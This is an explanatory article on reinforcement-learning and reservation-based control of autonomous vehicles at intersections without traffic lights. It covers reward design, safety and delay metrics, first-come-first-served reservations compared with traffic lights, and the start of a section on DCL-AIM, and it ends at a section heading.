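# Reinforcement learning for collision-free crossing at intersections without traffic lights, and how its safety is measured

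## Crossing without traffic lights: the task and its measures

An unsignalized intersection is a road crossing with no traffic lights in operation. Human drivers there use signs, priority rules and each other's movements to work out who goes first. Self-driving cars that exchange data by radio, called connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs), could settle the order before any of them reaches the crossing. Many research groups have trained CAV controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. They evaluate the controllers by how many vehicles get through, stop or collide, and by how long the crossing takes.

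### Conflict points

The most common intersection layout, according to *Chapter 13* of a Texas Department of Transportation manual, has four legs, the road segments that meet at the crossing. Drivers on each leg can usually turn left, go straight or turn right, which makes twelve movements in all. Engineers describe the danger of a layout by its conflict points, which the North Carolina Department of Transportation's *C62 Guidance* defines as the spots where two traffic streams cross, merge or separate. One vehicle has to act there to avoid the other, usually by slowing or stopping, so conflict points are a source of both crashes and delay.

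The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) counts 32 conflict points at a conventional four-leg intersection: 16 where paths cross, 8 where they merge and 8 where they separate. A three-leg junction has nine. Crossing points are more dangerous than the other two kinds. Studies of automated crossing mostly ignore the separating points, since two cars that leave the same lane for different exits only have to keep their distance from each other. *D-HAL* (Li, Wu and He, 2023), for example, defines a conflict point as the place where two fixed paths intersect inside the crossing. Without the separating points, 24 of the 32 remain.

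Two vehicles, such as two cars going straight in opposite directions, can cross at the same time if their paths share no conflict point. Otherwise, they have to pass the shared point at different times.

### Who sets the order

Traffic lights separate vehicles in time by giving green to one group of compatible movements while the others wait. A central manager does this for individual vehicles. A roadside computer receives requests by radio and assigns each car a priority or a time slot, in the simplest case first come, first served. The manager has information about the whole intersection, but it requires new infrastructure. Li and colleagues point out that a large city would need new computing power at every intersection, and that central control also requires precise communication and synchronized clocks. In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) designed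 a scheme with no manager, citing the cost of infrastructure.

Without a manager, the vehicles send each other their positions and intentions, and each one decides for itself. This uses computers that the cars already carry, but a late or lost message can leave two cars with different information about the same traffic. *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hybrid, in which a roadside unit reports the movements of human-driven cars, which cannot transmit, but makes no decisions.

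### How a controller learns to cross

Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, a survey, set out the standard framework. At each time step an agent, here a vehicle, receives an observation of its surroundings and takes an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and a new situation. The function from observations to actions is the policy, usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

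$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. Fan and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$ with ten decisions a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. In the common actor-critic methods, one network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward to expect. After each batch of simulated driving, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than estimated and lowers the probability of the others.

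Studies differ a lot in what each vehicle observes. Fan and colleagues give each vehicle the last reported state of up to three cars nearest the stop line on every incoming lane, though some of those reports may be out of date. Lifshits, Bilik and Katz (2026), in *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, give each vehicle only its own position and velocity, plus four numbers that a central network computes from the whole scene and broadcasts to all vehicles. Both intersection studies start from positions and speeds, whereas some other driving research trains policies on camera images. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes dozens of examples of image-based training.

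The actions are few, because the vehicles normally follow fixed paths and only their speed is open:

- Li and colleagues let a vehicle choose any acceleration between its hardest braking and 4 m/s², five times a second.
- Lifshits and colleagues allow two actions, accelerate or decelerate. Each shifts the target speed by 5 m/s, once a second, and there is no option to hold speed.
- Fan and colleagues allow Stop or Go, and only for the first CAV in each lane. Ordinary car-following rules move the vehicles behind it.

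Designers set the trade-off between safety and time through the reward. D-HAL itself learns without a reward, but Li and colleagues compare it with three reinforcement learners that gain 100 for a safe crossing and lose 100 for a collision. These learners also lose 0.2 at every step before they cross, or 1 if a conflict is looming. Lifshits and colleagues give 50 for crossing and subtract 300 for a collision and 5 for each step. Ignoring the discount, colliding instead of crossing lowers their reward by 350 and waiting one more second lowers it by 5, so an extra second of waiting raises the expected reward only if it cuts the chance of a collision by more than 5/350, or about 1.4 percentage points. With the rewards in Li and colleagues' comparison, the threshold for an extra second is 0.5 points when no conflict is looming and 2.5 points when one is. A learner that maximizes such a reward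 perfectly will still accept some risk of collision if avoiding it takes long enough.

For this reason, some designers add a safety layer, a fixed check that can override a learned action before the vehicle carries it out. In SIGN-MAPPO, the check changes Go to Stop when a conflicting vehicle has higher priority. Fan and colleagues also use a much more detailed reward function with eight parts, one of which rewards a vehicle for yielding to a longer queue.

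If each of 20 vehicles has two possible actions, there are more than a million joint actions at every step, too many for one controller to explore. The usual approach, called centralized training with decentralized execution, is to train a single policy on the pooled experience of all the vehicles and then run a copy in each one, which acts on its own observation. But Hua and colleagues explain that each vehicle's environment keeps changing, because it includes other vehicles that are also learning. Li and colleagues note that identical policies are also prone to dilemmas. For example, two cars in mirror-image positions may both go or both wait.

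### The measures

Suppose a test has $N$ vehicles and $R$ separate runs. The usual measures are these:

- Passing ratio $= N_{\text{crossed}}/N$, the share of vehicles that get through.
- Stop ratio $= N_{\text{stopped}}/N$, the share that halt before the stop line.
- Collision rate per vehicle $= N_{\text{collided}}/N$, or per run $= R_{\text{with collision}}/R$.
- Success rate $= R_{\text{all crossed safely}}/R$, the share of runs in which every controlled vehicle crosses without collision before time runs out.
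- Average travel time $= \frac{1}{N_{\text{crossed}}}\sum_i \left(t_i^{\text{out}}-t_i^{\text{in}}\right)$, from entering the controlled area to leaving the intersection, over the vehicles that crossed.
- Average delay $=$ average travel time $-\ t^{\text{free}}$, where $t^{\text{free}}$ is the time the same trip takes on an empty road.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. In one test run, 100 vehicles approach an intersection. Ninety cross, six collide in three pairs, and four are still waiting when the test ends. Sixteen of the 90 stopped before crossing, and none of the six that collided had stopped. The 90 took 15 seconds on average, compared with 10 on an empty road, and each of the four waiting vehicles had already spent 120 seconds in the controlled area.

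| Measure | Calculation | Result | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing ratio | 90/100 | 90% | Whether the other ten crashed or merely waited |
| Stop ratio | (16 + 4)/100 | 20% | How long each vehicle stood |
| Collision rate per vehicle | 6/100 | 6% | The four that never got across |
| Collision rate per run | 1/1 | 100% | How many vehicles were involved |
| Success rate | 0/1 | 0% | The 90 safe crossings |
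| Average travel time | 15 s | 15 s | All ten vehicles that did not cross |
| Average delay | 15 s − 10 s | 5 s | The same ten |

Several of these figures can look better even when the controller performs badly. A controller that holds every car at the line forever has a collision rate of zero. The six vehicles that collided never stopped before the line, which lowered the stop ratio. It would have been 26% if they had braked and waited. None of these measures counts near misses, which engineers measure separately.

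Travel time is the most misleading measure. If the average included the four waiting vehicles, it would rise to (90 × 15 + 4 × 120)/94, about 19.5 seconds, and the average delay would nearly double to 9.5 seconds. Even that is too low, since the four had not finished. Lifshits and colleagues warn that early collisions artificially shorten travel time, and Fan and colleagues give a similar warning about controllers that leave many vehicles behind. The gap is partly due to software defaults. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center, leaves unfinished vehicles out of its trip averages unless the user sets an option. SUMO's *Statistic Output* documentation tells users who compare simulations with a fixed end time to add these "missing" vehicles back. It also tells them to add the time vehicles spent waiting to enter the simulated road,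 which matters when the queue is too long for new arrivals to fit.

The success rate depends heavily on how the experimenter divides the traffic into runs. With the same 100 vehicles in 20 runs of five, the success rate is 90% if all ten failures fall in two runs. It is 65% if each of the three colliding pairs and four waiting cars falls in a different run, because seven runs then fail.

### One measure, several names

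Papers also name these measures inconsistently. Li and colleagues' "passing ratio" is the same measure as Fan and colleagues' "completion rate", while "success rate" has different meanings in different papers. Lifshits and colleagues count a run as a success if all the vehicles cross. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) counts a run as a success if the single learning car reaches its goal, and treats leaving the road as a separate kind of failure.

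Lifshits and colleagues also define collision rate as 100% minus the success rate. Runs that reach the time limit with a car still waiting count as failures, so this formula counts them as collisions even if no cars collided. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2026) avoids this by reporting success, collision and "other" outcomes, such as time-outs, in separate columns.

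A vehicle can also be counted as both completing the crossing and colliding. Fan and colleagues report that in one stress test 100% of vehicles completed the crossing and 8.42% were involved in a collision. If the invented test counted vehicles this way, its passing ratio could be 96%.

Studies also measure travel time from different starting points. Li and colleagues measure from 100 m before the stop line, and Fan and colleagues from 55 m before it. The approach alone takes about 6.7 seconds at the top speed in Li's study and about 4.0 seconds at the target speed in Fan's. Lifshits and colleagues count simulation steps, for cars that begin anywhere from 0 to 75 m out. Travel times are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within a study, on the same traffic.

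### Why the evidence comes from simulators

A traffic simulator tracks each vehicle's position, speed and route, and updates them all in small time steps. In SUMO, every vehicle picks its next speed from the state of traffic at the previous step before the program moves them all. The default step is one second, though Li and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both use a tenth of a second. A learned controller runs as a separate program that reads the traffic state and overrides the speeds of its own vehicles. SUMO's built-in drivers are supposed to avoid crashes, so researchers have to switch off some of the safety checks if they want the controller's mistakes to cause crashes.

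The simulator's settings also determine what counts as a collision. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, SUMO by default registers a collision when the gap between two vehicles on the same stretch of road falls below 2.5 m, even if they never touch. It registers collisions between vehicles crossing inside a junction only if the user turns on an extra check, and never at junctions of the type it calls "unregulated". After a collision, SUMO by default moves the following vehicle to the next road of its route, where it can continue its trip. A collision count of zero therefore means little unless the researchers report these settings. In SUMO's *TripInfo* output, a vehicle counts as stopped, or "waiting", when its speed is at or below 0.1 m/s, and one vehicle can add several stops to the count.

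Nearly all the evidence on these controllers comes from simulation, mainly because of how they are trained. A reinforcement learner learns to avoid collisions by having them. The two controllers that Lifshits and colleagues trained for comparison collided in 132 and 147 of their 900 training runs. The reinforcement learners in Li and colleagues' study trained for 8 million steps. If each step is one vehicle's decision, taken every 0.2 seconds, that is around 440 hours of driving. A simulator also lets researchers test every controller on identical traffic, which is impossible on a real street, and fill the road with more CAVs than are yet in use. Hua and colleagues also cite technological, legislative and societal barriers to real-world use.

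Simulation loses some realism, and how much varies between programs. Lifshits and colleagues chose HighwayEnv, a simulator with simple vehicle motion and no sensor noise or delay, so that differences in the results would come from how the cars coordinate. This is a reasonable way to compare coordination methods, but a much weaker basis for predicting how often real cars would collide.

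## First come, first served: the reservation system and its contest with traffic lights

The best-known alternative to traffic lights for CAVs is a reservation system, which Dresner and Stone (2008) developed in full in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*. Its central manager serves cars first come, first served (FCFS). The system doesn't learn, but researchers who train controllers by reinforcement learning often use FCFS as a baseline. In its first tests, FCFS performed far better than traffic lights. Later studies found that lights performed better at busy crossings. Differences in traffic volume, safety margins and how well the researchers timed the light explain most of the disagreement.

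### How a car reserves its crossing

Two kinds of program share the work: a driver agent in each car and an intersection manager at the crossing. The manager divides the area inside the crossing into a grid of square tiles and records which car holds each tile at each moment. A car may enter only with a reservation, which it gets as follows:

1. The driver agent estimates when the car will reach the crossing and how fast it will be going. It sends this to the manager by radio, along with the car's size, its acceleration and braking limits, and the turn it will make.
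2. The manager simulates the car's path across the grid in small time steps and notes which tiles the car would cover at each step. It first tries a path on which the car accelerates as hard as it can up to top speed. If that fails, it tries one at constant speed, unless the car would arrive slower than 10 m/s and block the tiles for too long.
3. If one of these paths is free, the manager reserves the tiles and sends back a confirmation with the start time, the exit lane and the accelerations that the car must follow. If both paths run into another car's tiles, it refuses.
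4. After a refusal the car slows down and tries again. The manager ignores new requests from it for half of its remaining time to the crossing, up to half a second, so cars near the line can try more often. A car that still has no reservation at the line stops there.

For the check in the third step, let $S(t)$ be the set of tiles that the car would cover at time $t$, and let $b_s$ be a safety margin in time for tile $s$. The manager grants the request only if, for every $t$ on the path and every tile $s$ in $S(t)$, no other car holds $s$ at any time between $t-b_s$ and $t+b_s$.

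This time buffer allows for cars that run slightly early or late. It covers more road at higher speeds, but only along the direction of travel. Dresner and Stone add a small fixed margin around the car for sideways errors. A large margin would also be safe, but would stop cars in neighbouring lanes from crossing side by side. Tiles at the edge of the crossing get a longer time buffer, equal to a normal following gap, because a car going straight at full speed could otherwise come out right behind one that has just turned slowly into the same road. The system gets most of its efficiency inside the crossing, where short buffers let cars pass close to each other.

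Cars don't always cross in the order they make their requests. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) gives the example of three cars that request in turn to go south, west and north. The westbound car has to wait because its path conflicts with the southbound car's, but the northbound car can cross at the same time as the southbound one. Within a lane, Dresner and Stone had to enforce the order. In early versions of their system, cars further back reserved tiles that the front car needed, so the front car waited at the line and blocked the cars that had reservations. The manager now uses each car's planned arrival time and speed to estimate its distance to the intersection. After refusing a car, it rejects requests from further back in the same lane until a nearer car has a reservation.

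A lost message delays a car but does not cause a collision, since a car without a confirmation does not enter the intersection. Dresner and Stone exclude "gross vehicle malfunction" from the safety guarantee.

The same protocol works with other rules for granting reservations, because a car only needs to be told whether it has one. The manager can imitate a stop sign by refusing every car that has not stopped, or a traffic light by granting each car a time when its lane has green. Dresner and Stone also built a hybrid for mixed traffic, in which human drivers obey real lights and autonomous cars can cross on red if FCFS finds them free tiles. When ambulances or fire engines are approaching, another variant grants reservations only in their lanes.

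### The first comparisons with lights and stop signs

Dresner and Stone wrote their own simulator and measured delay relative to a trip driven entirely at the speed limit. In their first test, each road had one lane in each direction, nobody turned, and the speed limit was 25 m/s. They compared FCFS with three fixed-time lights, with periods of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. The 10-second light worked well when traffic was sparse, and the longer periods did better as traffic grew. At about one vehicle a second, all three lights were past their capacity, while FCFS on a grid of only 2 × 2 tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip.

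A cruder version of FCFS, which treated the whole crossing as a single tile, broke down at around 0.65 vehicles a second. Cars in this early simulator could not accelerate inside the crossing, so a car that had slowed down while it lacked a reservation held the tile for longer. The next car then had to slow down even more, and eventually traffic locked up.

The second test had three lanes in each direction and a 24 × 24 grid, and it let cars accelerate inside the crossing. One car in ten turned. The average delay under FCFS never exceeded about 0.35 seconds, at traffic levels up to roughly 2.5 vehicles a second. As a benchmark, Dresner and Stone ran the same traffic with cars that could not detect each other and drove straight through one another. FCFS stayed within a second of this benchmark. The imitation stop sign was about 3 seconds slower than the benchmark in light traffic, and slower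 still in heavier traffic. A real stop sign would cause even longer delays, since human drivers judge gaps less precisely than the manager does.

Dresner and Stone compared these figures with results for the traffic lights from the first test, which had served a crossing with one lane each way. Nobody had tuned those lights to the traffic either. In *Automated Intersection Control*, Fajardo, Au, Stone and colleagues (2011) called the earlier signal timings "ad-hoc" and repeated the comparison with better ones from Synchro. According to the Federal Highway Administration, this commercial program is among those engineers typically use to work out timing plans.

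The simulated intersection had four approaches with three lanes each, and FCFS ran with three sets of safety buffers. The smallest set had a 0.25 m margin around the car and time buffers of 0.1 seconds inside the crossing and 0.25 seconds at its edge. The largest set tripled all three. The table gives the average delay in seconds.

| Traffic | Optimized light | FCFS, smallest buffers | FCFS, middle buffers | FCFS, largest buffers |
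|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cars an hour straight on, each approach | 3.98 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 600 an hour | 4.30 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 an hour | 9.11 | 0.67 | 1.84 | 4.51 |
| 1,000 left-turners an hour from one approach against 1,000 an hour straight on | 16.06 | 0.69 | 1.93 | 9.50 |

Fajardo and colleagues found that first come, first served (FCFS) caused less delay than traffic lights in every case they ran. With the largest buffers, delay at the lights was about 11 times that under FCFS in the lightest traffic, but only 2 times at 1,000 cars an hour and 1.7 times in the left-turn case. They conclude that FCFS cuts delay by an order of magnitude in all cases, but in heavy traffic this is true only with the smallest buffers.

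They also did not load the crossing very heavily. If the turning volumes they give (100 left and 200 right) apply to every approach, the third row comes to 5,200 vehicles an hour, or about 430 per lane. A lane with a steady green can carry roughly 1,800 an hour.

### Why traffic volume matters

An invented example shows why FCFS can do better than traffic lights at one traffic volume and worse at another. Two one-way, single-lane roads with equal traffic cross. Consecutive cars can enter the crossing $h = 2$ seconds apart if they come from the same road, but must enter $c = 4$ seconds apart if they come from different roads, so that the first car is out of the way.

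If cars arrive in random order, the next car comes from the other road with probability $p = 0.5$, and the average gap under FCFS is

$$\bar g_{\text{FCFS}} = (1-p)\,h + p\,c = 0.5\times 2 + 0.5\times 4 = 3\ \text{s}$$

This gives a capacity of 3600/3 = 1,200 vehicles an hour.

A traffic light changes direction more slowly. Say that 6 seconds pass between the last car from one road and the first from the other. But the light changes direction far less often. If it serves $n = 10$ cars per phase, there are nine gaps of 2 seconds for every gap of 6, and the average is

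$$\bar g_{\text{light}} = \frac{(n-1)\times 2 + 6}{n} = \frac{18+6}{10} = 2.4\ \text{s}$$

or 1,500 vehicles an hour. The light has the larger capacity as soon as it serves more than four cars per phase.

FCFS may not reach 1,200. If only the front car in each lane can make a request, then once both roads have queues, the car at the front of the other road has always been there longer. The roads alternate, every gap is 4 seconds, and capacity falls to 900.

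In light traffic, capacity hardly matters, and cars are delayed mainly by red lights. With ten cars per phase, the full cycle lasts 48 seconds, of which each road has green for 20 and is closed for 28. A lone car that arrives at a random moment finds the road closed with probability 28/48 and then waits 14 seconds on average, so its expected wait is about 8.2 seconds. Shortening the phases to two cars each would cut the expected wait to 4.5 seconds, but capacity would drop to 900 vehicles an hour.

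The average wait under FCFS follows from a standard queueing formula for random arrivals,

$$W = \frac{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[g^2]}{2\,(1-\lambda \bar g)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of arrivals per second and $\mathbb{E}[g^2] = (2^2+4^2)/2 = 10$. The wait is 0.2 seconds at 120 vehicles an hour, 1.7 at 600, 8.3 at 1,000 and 18.3 at 1,100. At 1,200 the queue grows without limit, while the ten-car light can cope with up to 1,500. FCFS is therefore much better for most of the range and then suddenly much worse, with the switch somewhere between 1,000 and 1,200 vehicles an hour.

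The comparison between FCFS and traffic lights depends heavily on how much time is lost when the crossing direction changes. *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (Tachet, Santi and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same kind of crossing, where the gap between cars depends on whether the direction changes. In its model, a change of direction adds about 1.47 seconds to the gap between autonomous cars, whereas a light takes 5 to 8 seconds to change over. FCFS then has slightly more capacity than the paper's fixed-time light and far less delay: 1.05 seconds against 5.45 at an arrival rate of 0.3 vehicles a second, and 5.06 against 99.76 at 0.49. With these switching times, the light only catches up with FCFS when it serves about 7 to 11 cars per phase.

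Tachet and colleagues' best strategy groups cars from the same road, which is the main advantage of a traffic light. It collects requests over a short interval, then sends all the cars from one road through together before the cars from the other. With large enough batches, this doubles the capacity of the fixed light. In light traffic, the batches shrink to single cars and the strategy becomes FCFS.

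The two-road example mainly leaves out parallel crossing. At a real four-leg crossing with several lanes, many cars can be inside at once. This helps FCFS, because a change of direction no longer stops everyone, and it helps a light, because several lanes can have green together. But a car that crosses several lanes needs a gap in each of them at the right moment, and a random order rarely provides this. The example also ignores turning cars, the time cars need to get moving after a stop, and unequal traffic. If nine cars in ten came from one road, the direction would change only 18% of the time and the capacity of FCFS would rise to about 1,525 vehicles an hour. Simulation is needed to tell whether these omissions favour FCFS or the light on balance.

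### What makes a fair traffic light

Whether a controller beats traffic lights depends on the kind of light it is compared with. The simplest kind uses fixed timing, in which the cycle and each direction's share of green follow a set plan that may vary by time of day.

The standard method for choosing the cycle length is Webster's formula. The University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination* gives it as

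$$C_0 = \frac{1.5\,L + 5}{1-\sum_i V_i/s_i}$$

where $C_0$ is the cycle length in seconds that minimizes delay and $L$ is the total time lost to phase changes in one cycle. For each phase $i$, $V_i$ is the traffic flow in its busiest lane and $s_i$ is the flow that this lane could carry if the light stayed green. If the cycle is too short, the crossing loses too much of each hour to changeovers. If it is too long, cars wait at red for no good reason.

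For the two invented roads, $s$ is 1,800 vehicles an hour. Each of the two phase changes loses 4 seconds (the 6-second gap minus the 2 seconds cars need anyway), so $L$ is 8 seconds. The Idaho page recommends rounding up to a multiple of 5 seconds.

| Total demand (vehicles/hour) | Webster cycle | Rounded | Capacity at that cycle | Average wait of a lone car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 21.9 s | 25 s | 1,224/hour | 5.4 s |
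| 1,000 | 38.3 s | 40 s | 1,440/hour | 7.2 s |
| 1,200 | 51.0 s | 55 s | 1,538/hour | 9.0 s |
| 1,500 | 102.0 s | 105 s | 1,663/hour | 15.2 s |

An experimenter can make another controller look good by comparing it with a light from either end of this table, at a volume that light doesn't suit. A 25-second light that suits 400 vehicles an hour is overloaded at 1,250, although a retimed light could easily handle that volume. A 105-second light makes a lone car wait almost three times as long as a 25-second one. To compare a controller fairly with lights across a range of volumes, researchers have to retime the light at each volume.

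According to *Optimal Cycle-Length Formulas for Intersections With or Without Transit Signal Priority*, Webster's formula applies to isolated, fixed-time intersections with spare capacity. As demand approaches capacity, the formula's denominator approaches zero and the cycle length it gives grows without limit. A traffic light timed by the formula is therefore also a poor baseline in very heavy traffic.

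Many real traffic lights respond to traffic. An actuated signal detects waiting vehicles and extends or skips phases accordingly. Fully actuated signals, as the Oregon Department of Transportation describes them, have detectors on every leg and set the cycle and green times from the demand for each movement. Adaptive systems keep revising their timings from recent or predicted traffic, often for several intersections together. In light traffic, where FCFS has its largest lead, an actuated signal wastes much less time than a fixed one. Fajardo and colleagues left actuated signals for later work, so their results do not show how much of that lead would remain against them.

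Longest queue first (LQF), another common baseline in research, gives the crossing to the direction with the longest queue. This suits uneven traffic better than a fixed plan, but LQF's capacity depends heavily on how often it may switch. Suppose the two invented roads have equal queues and LQF picks again after every car. Serving one car makes that queue the shorter one, so the right of way alternates. The mean gap is then 4 seconds, longer than under FCFS with random arrivals. To match the capacity of a traffic light, LQF needs a minimum green time or a rule for clearing a whole queue.

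A comparison can also be unfair to traffic lights if only the controller without lights benefits from autonomous driving. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation Comparisons of Vehicle-based and Phase-based Traffic Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that most earlier comparisons had this flaw. CAVs at a light could know its timings in advance, adjust their speed early and enter on green without stopping. They also do not need the long gaps that human drivers leave.

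### Equal cars at a busy crossing

Yang and colleagues ran the comparison without these handicaps. They simulated a four-leg crossing with twelve lanes for incoming traffic, a third of which turned left. They left out right turns, since these did not conflict with other movements. All controllers had the same speed limits and minimum gap between cars, 1 m at first. The light had four phases, and for each traffic pattern the researchers tried cycles from 16 to 120 seconds and kept the one with the lowest delay. They compared the light with FCFS and an optimizer from Levin and Rey (2017), in *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles*. The optimizer assigns crossing times to a whole group of approaching cars to minimize their total delay, rather than answering requests one by one.

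In light traffic, FCFS and the optimizer caused almost no delay, while the light delayed each car by up to 8 seconds. At 2.0 vehicles a second (7,200 an hour), the average delay under FCFS was 8.2 seconds. At 2.1 it was 118.9 seconds, and the queue was still growing when the simulation ended. The optimizer remained stable up to about 3.4 vehicles a second. The light was still stable at 4.0, the highest demand in the test, with a 30-second cycle and an average delay of 14.1 seconds. The light therefore carried at least twice as much traffic as FCFS, a bigger advantage than in the two-road example, even though cars here could cross in parallel on many lanes.

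These results are compatible with those of Fajardo and colleagues, whose busiest symmetric case comes to around 4,400 vehicles an hour without right turns, well below the point where FCFS broke down for Yang's team. FCFS did better at traffic levels above that point in Dresner and Stone's second test, probably because only about one car in twenty turned left and the speed limit was higher. It was 25 m/s, compared with 15 m/s straight on and 10 m/s for left turns in Yang's crossing. Slower cars hold their tiles for longer, and left-turning cars cross the paths of more traffic.

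Larger safety gaps shifted the balance further toward the traffic light. When Yang and colleagues raised the minimum gap from 1 m to 4 m, delay began to climb steeply at about 1.4 vehicles a second under FCFS, 1.8 under the optimizer and 3.5 with the light. With a gap of 8 m, the light already had the lowest delay at 1.0 vehicles a second, which they call "a quite low traffic demand level". A larger gap adds a little time between cars that follow each other and a lot between cars that cross, so it increases delay most under controllers that change direction most often.

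The layout also matters. At a T-junction with nine conflict points, compared with 40 in the four-leg layout, the optimizer had the lowest delay at every demand level. A light at a T-junction must use two of its three phases for left turns from a single direction, and with fewer conflicts the optimizer can plan for more cars at once.

### When the lights belong to a network

Levin, Boyles and Patel looked for situations in which replacing lights with FCFS makes traffic worse, and found three mechanisms. The first is fairness between unequal roads. In their example, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane side street, and in each 6-second step the crossing can pass either six main-road cars or two side-street cars. For two steps, six cars arrive on the main road and two on the side street, so demand is twice the capacity. A light can let all twelve main-road cars through first, while the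 four side-street cars wait 12 seconds each, a total of 48 seconds. FCFS lets through three main-road cars for every side-street car, and the total delay is 96 seconds. The delay is longer because FCFS gives every car equal priority, even though one side-street car uses as much of the crossing's capacity as three main-road cars.

Coordinated lights on a main road can also let a group of cars meet one green after another. FCFS breaks up these groups. In Levin and colleagues' second example, six cars approach their second crossing on a main road while two cars approach it on a side street. A car can request a reservation only once it is on the road leading to the crossing, and the side street is longer, so its cars request first. The six main-road cars then lose 6 seconds each, or 36 in total. With coordinated lights, the two side-street cars would wait instead, for a total of 12 seconds.

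The last mechanism is route choice. Drivers can take a main road in 80 seconds or a shortcut in 60, but the shortcut ends at a light that gives it only 10 seconds of green after every 60 for the main road, so the main road is usually quicker. FCFS removes the wait, so everyone takes the shortcut, and 1,800 vehicles an hour try to use a road that can carry 1,200. The queue before the fork grows by 600 cars an hour while this demand lasts. A better rule at the end of the shortcut cannot fix this unless it delays or charges cars there even when the crossing is empty.

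Levin and colleagues then simulated parts of Austin, Texas, using traffic data from the regional planning organization and assuming that drivers choose the fastest route. The table shows the average travel time in minutes at the lowest and highest demand they report for each area.

| Area | Demand (share of the predicted level) | Existing control | FCFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamar and 38th Street, two main roads with five sets of lights | 85% | 17.6 | 19.8 |
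| | 100% | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| I-35 corridor, ordinary merging without lights | 50% | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| | 70% | 5.4 | 15.6 |
| Downtown Austin, 546 intersections | 70% | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| | 100% | 15.5 | 7.5 |

Lamar and 38th Street is the clearest case against FCFS, although Levin and colleagues report that FCFS did better than the lights there too when demand was lower than the table covers. They think that cars from small side streets held up the main road and that FCFS broke the coordination of the lights on 38th Street, but they did not isolate either cause. The I-35 corridor has no lights to compare with FCFS, but its result shows that FCFS can do badly where a motorway meets single-lane ramps.

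Downtown, FCFS cut travel time by 58% at the lowest demand but only 51% at the highest. Most crossings in the grid join similar streets, and drivers can route around a congested one. To simulate a whole city, Levin and colleagues replaced the tiles with a few regions of limited capacity inside each crossing. This is adequate for comparing networks, but it leaves out the close passes between individual cars that produced the very low delays at single crossings.

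### Better orders than first come, first served

FCFS is only one way to use reservations. Levin and colleagues note that a reservation system can always copy a traffic light, so with the right rule it never has to do worse than one. The practical problem is to find a rule that rarely switches the right of way between directions in heavy traffic and lets single cars through in light traffic.

One proposal is to auction priority. Levin and Boyles examined simple auctions in *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment* and found that much of the improvement over FCFS came from a randomizing effect that gave longer queues a larger share of the crossing, and had little to do with which drivers valued their time most.

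In *Are autonomous vehicles better off without signals at intersections?*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2022) modelled a crossing for centrally managed CAVs and computed vehicle paths that minimized total delay, once with signal phases and twice without. The first version without phases was overwhelmingly more efficient than the one with them. The second included a fail-safe buffer, an extra margin in case something goes wrong, and was only about as efficient as a well-optimized signal. This is stronger evidence for lights than showing that they beat FCFS would be, because the comparison is with the best order the researchers could compute.

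With the buffer in place, the optimizer also began to behave like a traffic light. Once congestion passed a certain threshold, it arranged vehicles into groups that took turns to cross, although the problem did not require this. As with the two invented roads, a larger margin increases the time lost at each change of direction, so the optimizer reduces delay by changing less often.

Computing an order like this is hard because every pair of cars with conflicting paths adds a yes-or-no decision about which goes first. Yang and colleagues cite a limit of about 30 vehicles for solving the problem in real time. Lu and colleagues found that signal phases make the computation much easier because they remove many of the conflicts in advance. Reinforcement learning offers another way around the limit, since most of the computation happens during training, before the policy controls any cars.

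## DCL-AIM: learning to cross with collisions ruled out by constraint

Wu, Chen and Zhu (2019), in *DCL-AIM*, were among the first to use multi-agent reinforcement learning to guide cars through an intersection without lights. They kept the grid of the reservation system but dropped the central manager, so approaching cars coordinate among themselves which one uses which part of the crossing and when. The program removes any combination of actions that would lead to a collision before the learner can choose it, rather than penalizing collisions in the reward. The learner then looks for the least delay among the remaining combinations.

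### Room to stop

Wu and colleagues simulated a four-way crossing with three lanes in each direction. They divided the crossing into a coarse grid of 6 × 6 cells, each 3.5 m wide, and a fine grid of 24 × 24 cells, each 0.875 m wide. The simulation advanced in half-second steps, and the speed limit was 7 m/s, about 25 km/h. A car's lane fixed its path, so the only decision was whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed.

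At every step a car occupies some cells and must keep others ahead of it clear. Wu and colleagues call the second group "desired cells". For a car with speed $V$ in cells per step and braking $a$ in cells per step squared, their number is

$$n=\max\left(\frac{V^2}{2a},\; d\right)$$

rounded up to a whole cell. The first term is the braking distance, and $d$ is the distance the car would cover in the next step, which matters only at low speed. On the fine grid, a car at the limit moves 4 cells per step and brakes at 1 cell per step squared, so it needs 4²/2 = 8 cells, or 7 m. At 3 cells per step it needs 4.5, which rounds up to 5.

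Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 14 m/s the same car would need 32 cells, more than the 24 cells across the crossing. The constraint adds little delay at 7 m/s, but it would add a lot on a faster road, where each car would have to keep much more of the crossing clear.

A car is in an independent state if its desired cells are free and no other car desires them. Its best action is to drive as fast as the limit allows. Otherwise, the cars whose cells overlap are in a coordinated state and choose a joint action. Two cars that can each keep going or slow down have four joint actions, and the program deletes the one in which both keep going. Because cars conflict only occasionally, this split avoids most of the growth in joint actions that makes a single controller for all cars impractical.

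### Learning from delay alone

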